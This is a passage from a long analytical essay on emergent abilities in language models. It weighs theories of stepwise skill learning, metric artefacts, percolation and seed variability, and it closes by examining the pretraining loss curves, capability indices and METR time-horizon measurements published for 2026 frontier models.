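Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, then solved a simplified version exactly. Their model already contains the correct parity function for every skill, and training only scales each function up, through a product of two parameters that stand for two layers. Each skill then follows an S-shaped curve whose speed is proportional to the skill's frequency. A real network also has to discover the parity functions. Nam and colleagues found that this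 slowed learning by a factor of 22 in a network with a single skill. They applied the same factor to a network with five skills, and it predicted quite well when the later skills would appear. But the control bits guarantee that no input requires two skills, so the experiment makes the skills independent by design, as the theory requires.

### Discrete steps in language models

Text has no control bits to mark which skill each token needs, so Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by tracking the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They call the second kind polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that such tokens need several quanta. Allowing several quanta per token makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can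 approximate any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues describe discreteness as probably their riskiest assumption.

They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest model. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the model's scaling exponent. The difference is within the error of at least 0.2, but an error that large would also make the result compatible with quite different theories.

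In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) divided the loss more finely, both by example and by direction of movement in weight space. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, digits that required a carry made up at most 51% of any group. With the finer division, they made up as much as 97%. The finer division therefore isolated learning to carry, which the ordinary curves had hidden. The loss along some directions also changed suddenly while the ordinary loss was smooth, including in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. However, their formula dates a breakthrough to the point of greatest acceleration, and every curve has one, so the number of dated breakthroughs is little evidence of how abrupt they were.

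In the largest test so far, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 110 language models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens of text and code. For each token in a fixed validation set, they fitted an S-curve to its loss during training and took the midpoint as its learning time. The drops in loss had similar shapes whether they came early or late, and the number of tokens learned at each time fell off as a power law. They could reconstruct the slope of the total loss from these learning times and one average drop shape. They then gave more weight to training text whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen interval, which made the validation loss fall 11% faster.

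This is good evidence that the total loss can fall smoothly while the loss on individual tokens falls very unevenly, but weaker evidence for discrete skills. A fitted S-curve has a midpoint even if the true curve falls in several small steps, and one token may draw on several skills. The cause of the plateaus is also unclear. The loss on each token dropped at similar times in three runs with different random seeds, whereas the timing would vary widely if a single neuron were searching. The timing should vary less in a wide network, because the neuron with the best start finds each direction first, so the agreement between runs doesn't rule out a search.

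A power law in the total loss is not evidence for discrete skills, because other theories also produce one. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two measurements of text to predict how loss falls as the amount of data grows: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Their formula has no free parameters and closely matched small language models trained on two datasets. The quanta model does worse here. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the quanta model to derive a joint law for model size and data.

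### Skills that build on one another

The additive theories assume that learning one skill neither helps nor hinders learning the next. This is false for staircase targets, where finding x₁ makes x₁x₂ easy to learn, and it may be false for language models too. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, the model passed that accuracy on the chained task no earlier than on either component. In 19 cases it did so before one of the components, and in 3 before both.

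This order doesn't establish that the components are prerequisites, though it is what one would expect if they were. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 85% of the time, it gets the chain right only 72% of the time, so the chain passes an 80% threshold later than the steps do, even if chaining them requires no further learning. A shared order could also reflect which skills are common in everyone's training data. The agreement between models fell substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each task relative to the model's own best score.

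In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) directly controlled the dependencies between tasks. With 64 unrelated parity tasks, each task's loss dropped abruptly, but the drop in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as a typical single-task drop. They then built 32 tasks that each combined a private parity with one shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned only the private parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0 but must guess when it is 1, so its loss averages half a bit. One task's loss paused at half a bit, then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity. Learning a shared component can complete many tasks at once, so their average loss can also drop abruptly.

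The dependencies between tasks also vary with the training data. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues changed only how often composite tasks appeared relative to the simpler tasks inside them. When the two were about equally common, the network learned the simple tasks first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently by learning them directly. Two models trained on different data mixes could therefore acquire the same abilities in a different order.

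### A jump from connecting facts

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues call abilities "emergent" only if they improve suddenly and together because the model has learned a general rule behind all of them. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with its own grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties. The entities and properties belonged to ten classes, and a sentence could combine an entity only with properties of its own class, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The transformer had to write valid sentences, unscramble sentences, and build sentences from given words.

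The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar became nearly perfect, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects go together suddenly rose from almost zero to perfect. Shortly afterwards, its scores on unscrambling and on building sentences from given words jumped. The losses on these tasks dropped, while the total loss looked smoother. In a third phase, the model began to learn which descriptions fit which entities, and eventually got more of these right than it could have by memorising the pairs it had seen.

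Lubana and colleagues explain the third phase by percolation, the physics of how scattered links join up into one large network. Draw a link between an entity and a property whenever a training sentence combines them. If the model has seen "tall man", "tall lawyer" and "the man walked", a chain of links leads from "lawyer" to "walk", and the model could infer that a lawyer can walk. While links are few, they form small islands and such chains are rare. Once their number passes roughly

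√(number of entities × number of properties)

a single cluster starts to take in a sizeable share of all the words. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, this takes about 4,000 links. The model sees new combinations at every step, so the number of steps before the transition should grow as the square root of the number of properties. Four times as many properties should double the wait.

When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, the start of the third phase scaled with the square root of that number, as predicted. The earlier transitions, which do not depend on these properties, did not move. This strongly supports percolation as an explanation of this one transition, but not of everything that happened in the same runs. The point at which the model learned to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so it came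 eight times later with four times as many properties. Lubana and colleagues leave this unexplained. The third phase also begins with a bend in the curve rather than a cliff, as percolation predicts, because the largest cluster grows continuously from the threshold. Percolation therefore does not explain the cliff at 1,000 steps.

Percolation, like the sparse-attention model, produces a power-law wait without a hidden direction. The wait comes from how many facts the model must see before they connect, so it does not require a weak gradient either.

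### Forecasting a single ability

If an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.0004. If the average is 2, that is a change of 0.02%, which ordinary fluctuations would hide. A smooth loss curve therefore limits how much of the text a sudden change can affect at once, but users may still care a great deal about the change. The formation of induction heads was visible as a bump in the loss curve because so much text contains repetition.

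The curve also doesn't show which ability comes next. In the additive model, its slope gives β, but exchanging the hidden directions of two parts would leave the curve the same. To forecast one ability, we would need to know how often text requires it and how hard it is to learn given what the model already knows. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating the first from the training corpus, but nobody can yet measure the second for natural text. The stable order that Liu and colleagues found is a partial substitute, since the order in one model is a guide to the order in the next, but we can't use it to predict when a model will gain an ability that no earlier model has reached.

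## When does a drop during training become a jump between model sizes?

When the loss on a skill drops sharply in every training run, the skill looks sudden across model sizes only if small models stop training on the plateau before the drop and large ones stop after it. Larger models must therefore learn the skill earlier or train for longer.

### Learning time and the training budget

Suppose the number of tokens a model needs to learn a skill falls with its number of parameters N as

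learning time = A · N^(−γ)

where A and γ are positive constants. If every model trains on the same budget of tokens, the smallest model that learns the skill in time has

N* = (A / budget)^(1/γ)

Suppose γ = 1/2, the training budget is 100 billion tokens, and a model with 1 billion parameters would start learning a skill after 200 billion tokens. The threshold is then 4 billion parameters. If the drop takes a tenth as long as the wait before it, only models with between 4 and about 4.8 billion parameters stop partway through, so the skill also appears suddenly as model size increases. With γ = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 1 trillion parameters, and the models that stop partway through span a 2.6-fold range of sizes. A skill that appears suddenly during training can therefore appear gradually across model sizes if learning time hardly depends on size.

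Training larger models on more tokens can produce a jump between sizes even if every size learns the skill after the same number of tokens. But Wei and colleagues point out that many families, such as GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, used the same number of training examples at every size. Jumps in those families need a different explanation.

The best evidence that learning time falls with size comes from small models. Baherwani and colleagues found the trend in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks, and found that beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the task of working out which of two people in a sentence received something, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned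 fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the one with 160 million. The attention heads that copy the right name formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens across the sizes examined.

Both results are consistent with a learning time that falls as models grow to a few hundred million parameters and then levels off, at least for skills this simple. Pythia models train on 300 billion tokens, so even 8 billion tokens is less than 3% of the run. By the end, every model except the smallest performed about equally well, and there was no jump between sizes in the finished models. However, Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models can learn, which excludes most abilities called emergent. They also plotted only one learning curve per size, and learning times vary widely between seeds, so the two largest models may have learned slowly by chance.

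A plot with few model sizes exaggerates any jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, could query GPT-3 models of only four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a rise anywhere between them looks like a single jump. The usual logarithmic axis for model size adds to the effect. If a score were proportional to the number of parameters and reached 100% at 175 billion, the four models would score 0.2%, 0.7%, 4% and 100%. On a logarithmic axis, this steady increase would look like a long plateau with a jump at the end.

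### The argument about metrics

The 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues lists many cases besides three-digit arithmetic. GPT-3 managed four- and five-digit addition only at 175 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The largest GPT-3 also failed a test of word meaning in context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no such design change.

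Wei and colleagues already suspected that some scores hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues developed this into a general explanation. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens:

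| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the model eliminates six of its ten errors, but its exact-match score rises by only about one percentage point. As accuracy rises from 90% to 97%, the model eliminates 1.4 errors, and the score rises by 42 points.

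Real errors are not independent. If one answer in ten were wrong in every token and the rest were right, the per-token error rate would still be 10%, but exact match would be 90% instead of 12%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that GPT-3's accuracy in multiplication and addition did fall roughly geometrically with the length of the answer. When they counted the number of wrong, missing or extra tokens instead, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models sometimes gave exactly the right answer. A test with few questions can miss these successes. With p = 0.3 and a five-token answer, a model gets 0.24% of its answers right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

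The explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but the evidence is less direct for other tasks. More than 92% of the sudden gains that Wei had marked by hand in BIG-Bench occurred under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use these metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced new "emergent" abilities. The average error of their image-reconstruction networks fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published ones, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

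Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) collected replies, including Wei's argument that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that nobody can predict which metrics will show a jump, so the abilities remain unpredictable. *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes a related point with an athlete whose jumping height improves steadily but who clears a one-metre hurdle quite suddenly. Many useful tasks are like the hurdle because they require a long chain of correct steps, and we often don't know how to divide them into steps until some model has solved them.

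If a jump disappears when researchers measure the probability of each token, no long search is needed to explain it. But a smooth curve doesn't rule out sudden learning, since a test with many questions averages over many skills.

### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

Some jumps remain under continuous measures, such as the one in the probability that Pythia models assigned to the right token. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, citing Schaeffer and colleagues, that 8% of the most abrupt cases in BIG-Bench remain emergent. But the 8% seems to be the remainder after the 92%, the cases that occurred under other metrics. Some of those metrics also exaggerate small changes, so the 8% is not a count of jumps that survived a continuous measure.

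Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of size, the results for models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and arithmetic word problems in both languages), performance stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

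For the two exams, this threshold also appeared in the probability of the correct option and in the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It fell before the threshold, but until the loss reached about 2.2, the models did no better than 0.75, which is the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. A model that confidently picks options at random gets 1.5 on average, so its score can halve just because it becomes less confident. A smooth improvement in the Brier score, such as the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for the LaMDA models, therefore need not mean that a model has learned anything about the questions.

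These results provide the missing link for larger models and harder skills. A larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so if it acquires a skill at a particular loss, it also acquires it earlier. For a fixed number of tokens, the loss depends on size as L(N) = L₀ + (N₀/N)^α, where L₀ is the floor and N₀ and α are constants. A threshold of η in the loss then becomes a threshold in size:

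N = N₀ · (η − L₀)^(−1/α)

Because α is usually small, this threshold is hard to predict. With α = 0.1, a 10% error in η − L₀ changes the predicted size almost threefold.

These results only partly fit the search theory. After the threshold, performance climbed gradually rather than jumping. All four benchmarks also had nearly the same threshold, whereas separate searches should end at different times unless the benchmarks depend on a shared skill. That skill is probably not just handling the multiple-choice format, since the word problems don't use it and a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer, and Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses between models trained on different text.

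### Two clusters of training runs

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small transformers of many sizes, with 250 random seeds per size for a counting task and 200 for addition. For addition, they trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For counting, they trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

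At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that failed on the longer problems and one that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the share of addition runs with an accuracy above 20% generally rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A single run per size will often show such a jump. If the probability of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In most of the other outcomes, a model succeeds at one size and a larger one fails.

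The clusters remained when performance was measured continuously, as the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over answers. On the counting task, widening the network at first lowered the share of successful runs, so average accuracy fell before it rose again, even though successful runs kept improving.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster scored near 0% and another at least 25%. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above 25%. The MMLU loss also had two clusters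 at the 10% mixture, and a statistical test put the probability of getting this pattern by chance from a single-peaked distribution below 0.001. The pretraining loss had only one peak, so models with similar pretraining losses could differ in this skill. One would not expect this from Du and colleagues' curves.

This experiment is a weak substitute for training from scratch, for several reasons:

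- Most of the network keeps its pretrained weights, so the models don't have to discover most of the features they need. The random restarts mainly test how the model reconnects these features to its output.
- Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model failed to answer in the required format. Many of the "successful" models had learned the format but little else.
- The smaller model made two passes over the data and the larger one five, so the difference between them may not be due to size alone.

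In a third experiment, transformers trained from scratch on an artificial fragment of English had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving the first one. The rules give different questions for sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". With three layers, the distribution of accuracy on such sentences across runs had a single peak around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs got them all right and some got them all wrong.

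The failed runs in this last experiment had learned a wrong rule that fits the training examples as well as the right one, so they were no longer searching for a rule. The counting and addition models had also all converged on problems of the lengths they trained on. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rightly cites two-cluster results as evidence that some jumps are real. But two clusters can form because runs settle on different solutions, rather than because some runs ran out of time during a search.

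### What a search predicts about random seeds

The search theory also predicts two clusters. In the noise-free equation for a single direction, the learning time for k > 2 is proportional to the starting correlation to the power −(k − 2). Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) note in *Escaping mediocrity* that √d times the starting correlation follows a standard normal distribution in high dimensions. The magnitude of this scaled correlation is below 0.32 in a quarter of starts and above 1.15 in another quarter. The learning times at these two quartiles therefore differ by a factor of 3.6 for k = 3 and 13 for k = 4. For k = 2, where the time depends only on the logarithm of the starting correlation, the factor is about 1.3 at d = 10,000.

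These figures and those below come from the toy model, not from measurements of language models. The equation is most reliable for k = 2, where Arnaboldi and colleagues found that it predicts the escape time well and that noise does not help the learner escape. For k ≥ 3, noise matters more. For odd k, the quartiles apply only to the half of runs that start with a positive correlation.

With k = 3, a training budget equal to half the typical learning time would let 18% of these runs finish the search. A budget equal to the typical time would let 50% finish, doubling that budget would let 74% finish, and quadrupling it would let 87% finish. Because the drop is short, nearly all runs would be either still on the plateau or past the drop. If larger models learn faster, increasing the model size at a fixed budget has the same effect as increasing the budget at a fixed size. The search theory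 therefore predicts two clusters of runs and a gradually rising probability of success. Zhao and colleagues' results show the same pattern, but probably have a different cause.

In a wide network, the neuron with the best start sets the learning time. If the neurons search independently, the typical time and its spread between runs are:

| Neurons | Typical time, k = 3 | Ratio of quartiles, k = 3 | Typical time, k = 4 | Ratio of quartiles, k = 4 |
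|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

For k = 3, a thousand neurons are about five times as fast as a typical single neuron, but another thousandfold increase cuts the time by only about a third. This fits the limited benefit of extra width in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments. For k = 2, Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that extra width can speed up learning only by a constant factor.

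The scatter between Pythia runs is harder to reconcile with a search by many independent neurons. With 1,000 neurons, a quartile ratio of 3.6 would require k to be about 12. If the scatter comes from a search, then either very few parts of the network can find the skill, or the parts depend on one another.

Width can help much more if the starting weights are sparse. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies parities of k bits with a fixed training set. If each neuron starts with non-zero weights on only s of the d bits, with s smaller than k, about d^s neurons and d^(k−s−1) samples are enough to identify the relevant bits. With that many neurons, some happen to start with all their non-zero weights on relevant bits, which is a far better start than dense random weights would give. Edelman and colleagues compare these neurons to winning lottery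 tickets. In their experiments, with 50 runs per setting, wider networks succeeded with less data.

They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the product of the numbers of parameters, training steps and samples must be at least about half the number of possible sets of bits times the desired probability of success. For six bits out of 100, there are 1.2 billion possible sets. A developer can meet this lower bound with a larger model, more training, more data, or many attempts that each have a small chance of success. The bound assumes the worst possible errors in the gradients, so it does not give the success rate of ordinary training.

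None of this explains why larger language models should learn earlier. If d is the width of the network's internal representations, doubling it would quadruple the number of samples needed for k = 3, while doubling the neurons from 1,000 to 2,000 would save only about 5%. Larger models would then learn later, contrary to what Baherwani and colleagues observed. The theory predicts the right trend only if the data determines d, so that d stays fixed as the number of candidates grows, or if a larger model starts with a much better candidate.

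### Too small, or stuck on a plateau?

A model may also fail because of a capacity limit, which means it is too small for the skill whatever its weights. With a search limit, suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them in time. Both limits produce the same jump in a plot of finished models. Wei and colleagues suggest two possible capacity limits. A task with many sequential steps may need a model with at least as many layers, and answering factual questions without reference material may need enough parameters to store the facts.

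In Zhao and colleagues' counting experiment, one-layer models counted almost perfectly at the training length but never succeeded on longer sequences, however wide they were. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width. They interpret these points as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably overestimate the minimum. However, even 200 failures show only that training rarely finds a solution, not that none exists.

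Baherwani and colleagues found a clearer example of a search limit. A transformer with one layer solved their linear-map task, but transformers with 8 or 12 layers failed within 10,000 steps. The deeper networks were large enough to solve it, since they could in principle do the same computation in one layer and pass the result through the others. The limit on head size is less clear. With the total width fixed at 128, a network of 128 one-dimensional heads learned the linear map quickly but learned cellular automata much more slowly, probably because each head has to store information about the current rule.

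In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues first trained a model with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, to change its starting weights. The model then tended to learn earlier to repeat words from its context, even when they counted the tokens from the artificial training. Its capacity was unchanged, so this suggests a search limit. But the artificial training did not consistently help the model continue numbered lists, and with only four seeds per condition, the difference could be partly due to chance.

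One could tell the two limits apart by helping a model just below the size at which a skill appears, for example with a training bonus for the right attention pattern or with many more examples of the skill. Training would then continue on ordinary text without the help. If the model keeps the skill and its general loss is as low as before, it was large enough, and the original failure was a search limit. If it never learns the skill even with help, a capacity limit is more likely, though the help may have been the wrong kind. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues did the first half of such a test and found that fine-tuning on the task itself made some abilities appear in smaller models.

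A third possible outcome is that the model learns the skill with help but loses it during ordinary training. In that case, the model has room for the skill but uses that room for something that lowers its loss more. The test also needs several seeds, because even if ten runs at one size all fail, the true probability of success could still be as high as 26%.

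## Do the jumps of frontier models in 2026 fit this account?

Only the developers could run such a test on the systems of 2026, because it requires saved checkpoints and enough computing power to continue the training. Outsiders have less evidence, but they can use the pretraining losses that OpenAI published for its models in November 2026 and Anthropic published for its own in December. Each company included at least one unreleased model.

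### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki published OpenAI's curve on 22 November. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out text, taken from its own codebase. The curve shows log-perplexity, another name for the cross-entropy loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. For GPT-6.2 Astra it was 0.761. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

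Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve and a second measure, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The figures in the table come from a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
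| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

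The losses of the two companies are not comparable, because they depend on the test text and on how the tokenizer divides it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that even OpenAI's own curve doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have an 11% higher loss per token, enough to hide a real improvement. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, a suspicion that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small.

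Kaplan adds, according to 机器之心, that a developer can change the loss without changing the finished model's performance. For example, lowering the learning rate on a different schedule at the end of pretraining, or adding a term to the training objective, can leave the loss higher without weakening the model after reinforcement learning.

The capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. In the usual formula, a model with ability A has an expected score of

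1 / (1 + e^(−s · (A − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and steepness s. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public index. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the three-point lead of Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra means little.

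Under this formula, a score rises from 10% to 90% when A increases by 4.4/s. Ability can therefore rise steadily while the score on a steep benchmark seems to jump. A sudden gain in one narrow skill would barely change an index built from hundreds of benchmarks.

### Gains without a lower loss

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.002, but the index score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same loss. Kaplan uses these cases to argue that a limit on pretraining loss would stop the wrong models.

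The equal losses are also a problem for the search theory. They do not rule out a completed search, because a new skill that matters for few tokens can leave the average loss almost unchanged. But a gain across many benchmarks would require many such skills. A more obvious cause is training after pretraining, together with the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Mowshowitz concludes that these account for almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

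In 2026 the loss and the index both improved, but at very uneven rates. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 the loss fell three times as much, but the index rose less than half as much. Anthropic's internal model of August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored lower on the index. 机器之心 reports a similar mismatch at OpenAI. It says METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the loss has improved faster since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the capability index.

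The models of 2026 are also not simply larger versions of earlier ones. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, often much less. Kaplan says better algorithms have become the main source of new capability, so the gains between these models are not jumps across model sizes. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against FLOPs, which would at least show how much of the recent fall in loss came from compute.

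### What a loss of 0.76 means

Pachocki also links levels of loss to abilities. The German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) reproduces part of his table, which pairs GPT-3.5's level of 0.99 with fluent conversation and the first version of ChatGPT. According to overfeed.news, he writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

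This resembles the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for exams and arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence. Their threshold was the same for models of different sizes, whereas OpenAI's curve has roughly one model at each loss level. The first model to succeed at a task would have some loss value whether or not that value was a threshold. To show that 0.76 itself matters, OpenAI would have to train different models to that loss, such as a small one for longer and a large one for less time, and find the same ability in both. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, also reached a new level in computer security, so the loss does not distinguish the conditions for one ability from those for the other.

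Results in mathematics also depend on how long a model works on a problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, presents a broad range of new results from an internal model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. As Pachocki points out, this kind of reasoning does not lower the pretraining loss. Repeated attempts can also help. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 1% of the time and a computer can check the proofs, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of solving it. A developer can therefore make a release look like a sudden advance by using more computing power on each problem, without changing the model's weights.

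Loss may be a better guide to what a model can do without such help. Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that its models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as the loss falls. The effects of a search during pretraining would have to show up in these tasks, because only they require the pretrained weights to supply the whole answer in one step.

### METR's task lengths

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, which is either measured or estimated. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of five hours completes about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, though it may finish them much faster.

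In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, or an eightfold increase per year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the trend from 2019 to 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year, or just under fourfold, and says it was unclear whether the more recent pace was really faster.

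Neither figure shows a jump. In a steady exponential trend, the length of the longest feasible task grows at a constant percentage rate, although on any single task models go from failing to succeeding.

Jumps are also hard to detect with this measure. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after that model. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a gap that would take over 14 months to cover if the horizon doubled every four months. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, few of the tasks were very long, and many of the human completion times for those long tasks were estimates. METR's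 new tasks address the shortage, but human comparisons become more expensive with each additional hour of task length.

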